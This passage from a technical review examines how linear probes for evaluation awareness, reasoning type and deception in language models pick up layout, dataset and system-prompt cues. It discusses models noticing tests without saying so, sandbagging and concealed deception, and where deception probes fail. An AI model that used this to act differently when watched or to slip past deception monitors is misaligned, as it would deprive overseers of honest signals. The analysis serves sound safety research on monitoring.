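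The training data partly support this. Both answers follow the same question, so any given layout is equally common in the two classes and the (p₁ − p₀)·*v* term vanishes. Layout can still affect the result if the two directions overlap, as in Klein's simulation. The choice of layer can also introduce a layout effect, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer with the highest AUROC on SAD, which may be the layer that best fits SAD's formatting. Each of the two surface baselines covers only one count, so they can't rule out an effect from features such as a list of lettered options. Nguyen and colleagues read individual prompts and noticed that those classified as tests often had more structure. Some misclassified user requests resembled math benchmark questions.

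### The power-law claim

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same questions, pooling and test set to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, and they describe the growth as a power law:

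|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c·Nᵏ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *k* are constants. The left side can never exceed 0.5, so a law like this could hold only over a limited range of sizes.

Taking the absolute value makes an AUROC of 0.3 count as much as one of 0.7. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, explains that the sign is unclear because the direction comes from answer tokens but the score averages over the whole prompt, so a higher score need not mean "more like a test". Nguyen and colleagues count low scores as test-like, although "Yes" was their positive example. The measure therefore captures how well the direction separates the two kinds of prompt, regardless of what the direction represents.

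Manek repeated the measurement with more sizes per family:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

No model family improves steadily with size. The smallest Llama model scored higher than the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found in a model 70 times as large. Yet when Manek asked the small Llama model directly whether the SAD prompts came from tests, only 50.8% of its usable answers were correct.

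Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded Qwen models because their results were anomalous, and suggested that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek tested for this on SAD. The models could not complete its questions from the first 60% of the text, and they predicted the questions less well than similar text from the same dataset. Simple memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation.

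In the two largest Qwen models, the signal was strongest in the first few layers. Chaudhary and colleagues found a peak at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B, which they did include in their trend. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early. Another possible explanation is that activations this early are still close to the tokens' starting vectors, so their average mostly reflects which tokens a prompt contains. The probe could therefore be detecting vocabulary and punctuation.

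The chat template also affects the signal. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with three templates, the default gave a much stronger signal than the other two.

### Four groups of prompts

Devbunova tested a more common way of training such probes, which is to contrast benchmark questions with chat messages. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are collections of exam-style problems. The chat messages each opened a conversation in ShareGPT, a collection of real user chats.

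The benchmark questions were longer than the chat messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova divided them into 30 length ranges and drew as many chat messages as benchmark questions from each range, which left 1,076 prompts per class with closely matched lengths.

Two more groups completed the crossed design. Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations, as test items without a benchmark layout. The ordinary requests with a benchmark layout were ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table gives the share of each group that the layer 24 probes classified as evaluation.

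| Prompts | Probe trained on the first and last groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items (MuTual) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the groups are weighted equally, the standard probe's accuracy is 51%, close to chance. Its results were almost the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Tone was not the cause, because the probe still classified almost none of the user requests as evaluation after DeepSeek rewrote them in formal, academic language but kept them as free text.

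The rewriting introduced its own artifact, because some templates led DeepSeek to fill in the answer, for example after the word "Answer:". The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had been hiding the effect of layout. They probably did so because the probe reads only the last token, and a rewritten question with the answer filled in ends differently from a real benchmark question, which stops before the answer.

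Of the standard probe's two failures, the 94.5% result is stronger evidence than the 0% result that the probe follows layout. The 0% came from lone opening lines of dialogues, which Devbunova describes as an approximation. Nothing in these lines marks them as tests, because the question and the answer options are missing, so a sensible reader would also score 0%.

The probe of Nguyen and colleagues may not fail in the same way, since its training data never contrasted layouts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of probe on Devbunova's prompts with ten Gemma models. The best layers had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, with an average of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.73 for the same models on SAD prompts. Crossing layout with context therefore lowered the AUROC only slightly. But these figures come from the best of 25 to 47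 layers in each model. Averaged over layers, the AUROCs on Devbunova's prompts were between 0.46 and 0.60, so choosing the layer after seeing the results may account for some of the remaining signal.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training on all four groups cut the false positives from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the new probe learned the underlying context once layout no longer predicted the label. But the test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so the training data included examples from every source.

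The perfect score on conversational test items is a reason for doubt. These items all came from MuTual and were shorter than the other prompts, so a probe could get them right by recognizing short lines of scripted dialogue. It could recognize the rewritten requests by DeepSeek's phrasing, the headings in the rewriting template or the subjects that ShareGPT users ask about. Apart from these cues, a rewritten request may contain nothing to show that it began as a real one.

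Data from Nayan and colleagues illustrate the problem. They used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-3-1B-Instruct and listed latents that were more active on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. The table shows the average values of two of these latents. The last column is an invented score that adds the first latent to four times the second.

| Prompts | Latent 547 | Latent 15800 | Combined score |
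|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1.6 | 12.3 | 50.8 |
| Conversational test items (MuTual) | 44.6 | 0.04 | 44.8 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 2.7 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| User requests | 13.8 | 1.0 | 17.8 |

Latent 547 is strongly active on MuTual and nearly inactive on benchmark questions. Latent 15800 is active on real benchmark questions, but hardly at all on MuTual or on rewritten requests with a similar layout. Neither latent tracks evaluation, yet their weighted sum separates the two evaluation groups from the two deployment groups. The sum fails on a fifth group, user requests rewritten in a formal tone. These average 46.6 and 1.1 on the two latents, for a combined score of 51.0, which is higher than that of real benchmark questions. These averages come from a different model than Devbunova's and are not evidence of what the repaired probe does, but they show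 how easily a probe could combine signs of particular sources.

A probe trained on deliberately meaningless labels would show whether the activations in Devbunova's experiment allow this. Suppose that each group's average activation were just a context part plus a layout part. For any linear probe, the average scores would then satisfy

benchmark questions + user requests = MuTual items + rewritten requests

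because each side includes both contexts and both layouts once. No probe could give the two groups on the left positive averages and the two on the right negative ones. If a probe trained on that grouping nevertheless succeeded, the activations would have to contain something else, such as traces of the sources, and the repaired probe could have used it too.

A more direct test would use sources that the probe has never seen. The conversational test items would come from another dialogue benchmark, with enough of each item kept that it is recognizable as a test. The user requests, including very short ones, would come from another chat collection, and a model other than DeepSeek would rewrite them. If the repaired probe still classified nearly all the new test items as evaluation and few of the rewritten requests, it would have learned something that generalizes beyond its sources. If it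 missed the new test items or flagged short user messages, its 100% on MuTual would have come from recognizing that dataset. Changing one source at a time would show which one the probe depended on.

### The disagreement over safety benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues also applied their probe to four collections of prompts that test for deception. It classified 37% of the short scenarios that reward lying as tests, along with 81% of the role-play prompts, 94% of the prompts that tell the model to hide a capability and 100% of the transcripts about insider trading. They take this as a warning that safety tests look artificial to models. Devbunova ran both the standard and the repaired probe on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public safety benchmarks. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation.

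Layout could explain both results. Most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are plain requests, much like chat messages. The prompts about hiding a capability contain multiple-choice questions, and the insider-trading transcripts are long sequences of emails and reasoning. The short scenarios, which had the lowest share, most resemble something a user might type.

The probes also differ in almost every respect, including the model, the training data and the pooling rule. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on SAD and used it for every other dataset. Long transcripts can have unusual average scores for reasons unrelated to testing, and that threshold would then classify nearly all of them the same way. Running both probes on both kinds of prompt in one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the probes.

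In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that layout alone does not explain how probes classify prompts. They applied the probe from Nguyen and colleagues to the 371 role-play prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one as a single conversational paragraph, without labels or headings. They generated seven rewrites of each prompt and kept the one that the probe scored as most like deployment. Even with this selection, the share classified as deployment rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. The probe still classified most of the rewritten prompts as tests, perhaps because of their subject matter. The rewriting also changed more than layout. In one example, an instruction to play an employee who spreads rumours became a first-person request for advice on doing so.

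Another possibility is that models recognize exam questions as tests but not harmful requests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions, 14.8% of its answers in real user chats, and 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench prompts. If other models are similar, Devbunova's 0% on HarmBench may be nearly right.

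However, the training may have produced this pattern. Before that training, 14.0% of HarmBench prompts and 9.5% of user chats led the same model to write in its reasoning that the request seemed intended as a test. Donnelly and colleagues note that the trained model responds to signs of a test question but not to signs of a requester's intent. Their results therefore make the third explanation plausible but do not settle the disagreement.

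### Why a format-driven probe does not rule out awareness

Even if a probe follows layout, the model may also represent the test context more weakly, as *u* is weaker than *v* in the algebra from the first section. Devbunova therefore claims only that the standard training method fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

Layout is evidence of a test, so a model may rely on it and be wrong about where a question came from. The four-group experiment labels a prompt "deployment" based on its origin. If the model believes a rewritten deployment request is a test, a probe that correctly reads that belief will output "evaluation", and the experiment will count this as a false positive.

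The same model shows some sign of this. Nayan and colleagues asked language models directly whether Devbunova's prompts were tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified more than 90% of the real benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified nearly all the deployment prompts in benchmark format as tests. The standard probe's mistakes thus largely match the model's own answers. This agreement doesn't show that the probe reads the model's judgment, since both could respond to layout independently. But it does mean the 94.5% can't be used as evidence that the model judged the prompts correctly and the probe missed it.

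Donnelly and colleagues' model is a clearer example of layout serving as evidence. Telling the model in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the share of MMLU answers with the section sign from 99.7% to 0.1%. The questions and their layout were unchanged, so the model was not simply reacting to lettered options. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced the share only to 98.3%, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model. Because the model learned this behaviour from documents written for the purpose, the experiment shows that a model can use layout as evidence, but not that ordinary models do.

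Answers to direct questions also suggest that some models can recognize tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one, so a reliable probe would be valuable.

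To check such a probe, researchers need labels for what the model believed about each prompt, and they can't get these from the dataset's origin. Donnelly and colleagues used the section sign as the label. They built ten linear probes on the original model and tested whether the probes could predict the sign from activations before the trained model wrote it. At the best position, just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. Another probe, built from prompts that openly state whether the model is talking to a user or an evaluator, reached 0.931 on the BBH reasoning problems but was close to or below chance on the other three datasets. All the BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

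## A reasoning-type probe that identified its datasets

Devbunova could separate layout from context because each context appeared in both layouts. Studies that probe for types of reasoning usually can't separate the reasoning type from the dataset, because they take each type from a different dataset. No statistical adjustment can fix this, since the label and the dataset always vary together.

### Three datasets, three labels

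Logicians often distinguish three types of reasoning. Deduction works out what must follow from the premises, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, seems to represent them separately. They took 250 questions of each type from a benchmark associated with it:

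| Dataset | Label | Content | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science exam questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2% |

The prompts differed in format even though they all used one template. The αNLI prompts had two options instead of four, and the template dropped the context from ARC prompts where it would have repeated the question.

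At each layer, they trained a logistic probe on the last input token. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, as expected for a token that is the same in every prompt, and rose to 100% at layer 32 in five-fold cross-validation. The three groups of activations barely overlapped. On their own, these results would look like strong evidence that the model represents each type of reasoning separately.

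A probe trained to predict the dataset also scored 100%. This was inevitable because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the two probes differed only in the names of their classes.

A probe given only the number of answer options should reach 66.7% accuracy, because a question with two options is always abductive and calling every question with four options deductive is right half the time. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%, which is chance, and take it as confirmation that the option count is an exploitable feature. The 33.3% figure is probably a mistake. A more useful check left out αNLI, so that every question had four options. The reasoning-type probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it did not need the option count.

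### Why subtracting the dataset also subtracts the reasoning type

In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each layer 32 activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%. They conclude that the original separation was entirely due to format.

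The test would have given this result even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. Let *h* be the activation for a question from dataset *k*, and let μ_k be the average activation for that dataset. Predicting *h* from the dataset alone gives μ_k, so the residual is r = h − μ_k. For any linear score with weights *w* and constant *b*,

average score in dataset k = w·(μ_k − μ_k) + b = b

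The average activation is the same for all three datasets, so a linear probe gives every class the same average score. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear probe can then have a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. Logistic regression minimizes a convex loss, and the average of a convex loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average score. Training therefore drives the weights to zero, and with three classes of equal size the accuracy is one in three.

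This argument holds whatever μ_k contains. A model could have a single coordinate that is 10 for every deductive question, 0 for every inductive one and −10 for every abductive one, regardless of layout. A probe on this coordinate would score 100%. Subtracting the dataset averages would turn every value into 0 and reduce the probe's accuracy to 33.3%, even though the coordinate encoded only reasoning type.

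The regression that Sahoo and colleagues used differs from plain subtraction in a few ways, none of which rescues the test:

- The option count adds no information, because the dataset determines it.
- Response length varies within a dataset, so the regression also removes its linear effect. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the residuals still average zero in each dataset, and the derivation holds.
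- They used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so subtracts slightly too little. With only the dataset as a predictor and a penalty of λ, a share λ/(250 + λ) of each dataset's difference from the overall average remains. For λ = 1, that is 0.4%. They don't report the penalty.
- They also don't say whether they refitted the regression in each cross-validation fold. If they fitted it once on all the questions, the leftover averages in the training and test folds have opposite signs, which can push accuracy below chance.

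These details could move the result a little above or below 33.3%, but whatever remains of the dataset averages still mixes layout, subject and reasoning type.

The proof covers linear probes trained on a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear probes may still recover the label and that a linear score can still rank the classes. For example, if one class scores 1 on nine texts and −9 on a tenth, while another class always scores 0, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

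Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the effects of option count and response length. This would not show whether the probe detects reasoning type either. LogiQA and ARC have the same option count but differ in much besides length, so a probe that still separated them could be using vocabulary, subject or reasoning type.

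### What the perfect score can support

The experiment shows that a score of 100% is no evidence for separate representations of reasoning types, since a probe can get that score by recognizing the dataset. It doesn't show that the model lacks such representations, or that the probe read format in particular. The datasets also differ in subject, which is a semantic confound, and in difficulty, as the accuracies in the table indicate. Differences in difficulty alone can give a probe a high score. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a probe that predicts after four tokens whether a solution will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

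Imperfect labels provide a better argument for the dataset explanation. Sahoo and colleagues note that the benchmarks don't match reasoning types perfectly, and that some ARC questions may need a mix of types. If 25 of the 250 ARC questions really called for deduction, a probe that tracked only reasoning type would disagree with 25 of the 750 labels and score 96.7%. A perfect score is easier to explain if the probe identifies the source dataset. The strength of this argument depends on how many questions are mislabeled, which they did not measure.

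They also looked for differences in the model's written solutions. They compared an embedding of each solution with embeddings of three short descriptions, one for each type of reasoning, and assigned the solution to the closest. The assigned type matched the label in 42.5% of cases. They consider this close to chance, which is 33.3%, and take it as a sign of a largely uniform strategy. But if they scored all 750 solutions, about 319 matched, whereas chance would give about 250 with a standard deviation of 13. The solutions therefore do differ between datasets in how similar they are to the descriptions, though this too could be due to subject and vocabulary.

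The last experiment was a steering test on at most 15 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. Sahoo and colleagues added a vector pointing from the average activation of one reasoning type to that of another, and counted how many answers became correct. For comparison, they repeated this with 20 random vectors of the same size.

| Direction added | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| From one reasoning type to another | 40.0% |
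| Random, average of 20 | 31.7% |

Their p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 questions, 40.0% is six corrected answers and 31.7% is just under five, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. The chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 random directions to get a p-value below 0.05.

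A larger test of this kind would have the same confound as the probe. The steering vector is a difference between dataset averages, so it may mostly reflect differences in layout and subject. Even if adding it doesn't improve the model's reasoning, a separate direction for reasoning type could still exist.

### Reasoning vectors from separate datasets

Wang and Lei (2026) still used one dataset per type of reasoning in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained a separate probe for each type to distinguish successful from failed reasoning. Within each probe, both classes come from the same dataset, so the dataset can't predict the label. The three probe directions were nearly at right angles, and they conclude that models represent the types of reasoning largely independently. But each probe was trained on a different dataset, so differences between the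 datasets could also explain the angles.

Directions from three unrelated datasets might be nearly at right angles anyway, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always are. Repeating the procedure on two deductive datasets would provide a baseline. If those two directions were also nearly at right angles, the angle between deduction and abduction would be weak evidence about reasoning.

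Each direction may also partly encode which prompt the model received, because the successful examples all came from a "strong" prompt designed to support correct reasoning and the failed ones from a "weak" prompt. Steering with the directions raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%, which suggests that they affect performance. But all three helped by similar amounts, so this result isn't evidence that they represent separate types of reasoning.

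### A dataset that could settle the question

The same material would have to appear under every type of reasoning. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) nearly meets this requirement for deduction and abduction. It has 216 problems of each type, built from the same 27 sets of terms and the same pairs of premises. In one pair, the premises are that all things that were in the bag are white and that these balls are white. The best hypothesis in the abduction task is that the balls were in the bag, while in the deduction task nothing follows about where they were. Both tasks offer three options, so a probe could not identify the type from subject, vocabulary or option count.

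The abductive and deductive problems differ in two ways that would need attention before anyone trained a probe on them. The correct answer is an affirmative statement in 81 of the abductive problems but only 27 of the deductive ones, and the numbers are reversed for negative statements. In the other 108 problems of each type, the answer is "neither". A probe that used only the correct answer could therefore identify the type in 62.5% of cases, though selecting equal numbers of problems with each answer from both types would fix this. The instructions also differ, since the abductive task requires a hypothesis and the deductive task a conclusion. Researchers could write many versions of each instruction and test the probe on versions not used in training.

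The model must also be able to do the tasks, or the labels will describe the reasoning each question requires rather than the reasoning the model performs. Without examples in the prompt, the models Abe and colleagues tested solved 31% to 42% of the abductive problems, where chance is 33%. With eight examples, Llama-3-70B reached 75% on abduction and 85% on deduction, so it would be a better candidate for probing.

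Induction could be added with computer programs. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes coding tasks in which the model predicts a program's output from its input (deduction), its input from its output (abduction), or the program itself from several inputs and outputs (induction). All three share the same subject matter, but their layout varies because the inductive prompts contain no program. *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025) also builds all three types from one scheme of hypotheses, rules and observations, but gives each type its own kind of puzzle.

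The strongest test would use several such sources, each containing every reasoning type, and evaluate the probe on one held out of training. Subtracting each source's average would then be legitimate, because it would preserve the differences between types within a source.

### When the final answer looks like computation

Layout can also mislead experiments that use no probe. To find out which steps of a model's written reasoning matter, researchers corrupt part of a finished solution, give it to a model along with the question, and measure how much accuracy drops. They take a large drop as a sign that the corrupted part does important computation.

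In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) ran this experiment with Qwen 2.5-3B on school mathematics problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Accuracy was 97% with the intact solution, 98% with the first third corrupted and 97% with the middle third corrupted. It fell to 21% when Garcia corrupted the last third, as it would if the model did its main reasoning there.

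Garcia then removed the final answer statement but kept all the reasoning. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points before. This is about a 19-fold reduction, but the ratio is imprecise because the 4-point drop is so small. A 6-point drop would have made it about 13-fold. Garcia's p-value of 0.022 applies to the 4-point drop, not to the reduction. Corrupting the middle now lowered accuracy the most, by 6.3 points.

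The method of corruption explains the result. It swaps arithmetic operators and adds one to numbers, so in the last third it can turn "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25", and the model copies the wrong number. The experiment had located the answer text. Varying the steps and the final answer independently, in 300 problems per combination, confirmed this:

| Steps | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
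|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy by only 5 points when the final answer was correct, but correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the final answer was wrong. Placement also mattered, as Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step of the solution and 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question.

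Replacing the answer line created a new artifact in some models. With one replacement sentence, a statement that the computation would be verified, Qwen 2.5-7B gave answers with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 problems. A more neutral sentence prevented most of these sign errors, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%, which makes its results harder to interpret than those of the 3B model.

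The finding applies to models reading finished solutions. When Garcia stopped the 3B model after the first step of its own solution, it could give only 3.5% of the answers it eventually got right, so the later steps did contribute. The tendency to copy is also weaker in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong final answer in 1% of cases, and when a solution had no answer line, corrupting any part of it lowered the model's score by at most 2 points.

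## Deception probes, system prompts and the choice of tokens

A deception probe can avoid the flaw of the reasoning-type probe if both of its classes contain the same sentences. In a common design, each statement appears once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Neither the statement's source nor its wording predicts the label, but the system prompt predicts it perfectly.

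### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply, such as one about the size of the blue whale. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activation of a single reply token which instruction came first. To score a new response, the probe scores each token and averages the results. Because the probe is linear, this is the same as scoring the average activation:

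average of (w·h + b) over the tokens = w·(average of h) + b

The score is therefore as sensitive to length and to massive activations as any other average.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took two precautions. First, they left the last five tokens of each statement out of the training data. Natarajan and colleagues explain that this keeps the probe from detecting whether the statement is true. Truth alone could not predict the label, since the same statements appear in both classes. But the ending also shows whether the statement fits the instruction, because a deceptive person would not correctly say that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Leaving out the ending makes the probe rely more on the instruction.

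Second, they ran the probe on ordinary answers unrelated to deception and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. This guards against a probe that flags nearly everything.

The probe did well on Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at the 1% threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

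A threshold set on ordinary answers can also fail when the format changes. If the layout of a new dataset raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but far more than 1% of honest answers can score above the threshold. If the layout lowers every score, all the lies can fall below it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe with the same kind of training data that did well at ranking one set of lies above honest answers at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. At layer 20, a similar probe usually scored the same lies below honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.12.

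### Whole responses and final tokens

In a 2026 test on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, similar probes transferred poorly between sets of transcripts released by Apollo Research, the group behind the original probe. Probes trained on one set and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.468, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same set. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards in every model, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are structured multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format could have caused the reversal.

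A follow-up experiment in September 2026 tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with 912 sandbagging responses. Each response had two versions: the original with its reasoning, and a fixed sentence that stated the same selected answer. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and a second averaged only the last four tokens. Both were trained on the same 287 role-play responses.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
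|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of format raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After the researcher later corrected an error in how the code had continued some training replies, the difference was 0.395.

The experiment shows that the measured transfer depends heavily on the pooling rule, but not that layout caused the original reversal. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had led to a response being labeled as sandbagging, and it changed the response's length and the position of the answer. In earlier tests, removing only the markup tags had not noticeably helped, and in Gemma-2-9B the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response result. The researcher chose the four-token window on a model from the same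 family as the test model. Each pooling rule also had its own probe, so the comparison does not separate the effect of averaging different tokens from the effect of training on them.

The probes may also have used the source of each question as a shortcut. The questions came from MMLU and from WMDP, a collection of questions about hazardous knowledge, and the source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Both changes in the table also appeared within each source, but only 21 deceptive responses came from MMLU and only 29 honest ones from WMDP, too few to rule out this shortcut.

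Averaging can also create a dependence on length in data that look perfectly controlled. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point this out for contrast pairs used to train truth probes. If two versions of a text differ only in their last token, all earlier activations are identical. For a text of *T* tokens,

difference between the averages = (difference at the last token) / T

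A difference of 5 at the last token averages 0.5 over a 10-token claim and 0.1 over a 50-token claim, so the signal is weaker in longer claims even if the model represents their truth just as strongly.

Other researchers read only the last token. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that combining tokens made its deception probes worse. The probes had to recognize arguments a model had written for wrong answers, and the best were more than 90% accurate. To check that the probes were not relying on correlated features, the researchers repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new one. In the larger models, a usable direction remained after dozens of rounds. This is weak evidence against reliance on correlated features, because a dataset with many of them would also leave many directions that predict the label.

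### Moving a truth probe to the end of the turn

The choice of token can matter even more for probes trained on plain facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes on questions that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered twice. The models answered truthfully as a helpful assistant, and falsely when the system prompt gave them a persona such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from 15 personas. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer as an ordinary assistant.

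One of the probes was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, without a chat template. The researchers changed its design in two steps. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training text | Token the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Last token of the statement | 0.628 |
| Bare statement | End-of-turn marker | 0.900 |
| Statement as a reply in a chat | End-of-turn marker | 0.899 |

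The whole gain came from reading the end-of-turn marker. Adding the chat template afterwards did not change this score, although it improved results on some other tests. The marker has the same advantages here as a fixed template token has for harmfulness probes.

Not every model improved. The two changes together lowered the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.735 in Gemma 3 27B and raised it only from 0.625 to 0.672 in Gemma 4 31B. A truth probe can therefore score low because it reads the wrong token, but no single token is right for all models.

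### True and false answers under one system prompt

In these persona responses, the system prompt again predicts the label perfectly, since every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, they put the flat-earther prompt before both a reply that the Earth is a globe and a reply that it is flat. As a further check, they placed both answers after the assistant prompt.

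The table shows results on Llama for two probes. The first is the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the activation of the model's yes or no when the model is asked "Did you lie?" after its answer.

| Prompt before the true answer | Prompt before the false answer | Answer that fits its prompt | Instruction-pair probe | Follow-up probe |
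|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Persona | Both | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| Persona | Persona | False answer | 0.438 | 0.328 |
| Assistant | Assistant | True answer | 0.819 | 0.991 |

The third row counts against the explanation that both probes relied on the system prompt, which the second row alone might suggest. The prompt is equally uninformative in both rows, yet in the third row one AUROC is only slightly below its original value and the other is higher. These results also rule out the simplest version of another explanation, that the probes fail whenever the model did not write the response under that prompt.

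The rows differ in which answer fits the prompt. Both probes rank the true answer above the false one when the true answer fits, and tend to do the opposite when the false answer fits. Averaging the two shared-prompt results, so that each answer has the advantage equally often, gives 0.63 for the instruction-pair probe and 0.66 for the follow-up probe. By this measure both detect truth to some extent, but much less well than the first row suggests.

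Some probes' scores changed little under the shared persona prompt. The chat-adapted truth probe went from 0.899 to 0.885, and a probe trained on DolusChat went from 0.906 to 0.901. DolusChat pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same system prompt and question, so the system prompt doesn't predict the label. That can't be the only reason for the probe's stability, since the follow-up probe also failed in Gemma models where it had started with almost perfect scores. In Gemma 4 it dropped from 1.000 to 0.171. The chat-adapted truth probe dropped to 0.215 there, even though its training data contain no honest or deceptive instructions.

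### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

True and false answers can differ in meaning as well as in truth, and von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of three such semantic confounds. In each test, truth and the confound are negatively correlated, so a probe that tracks the confound scores below 0.5.

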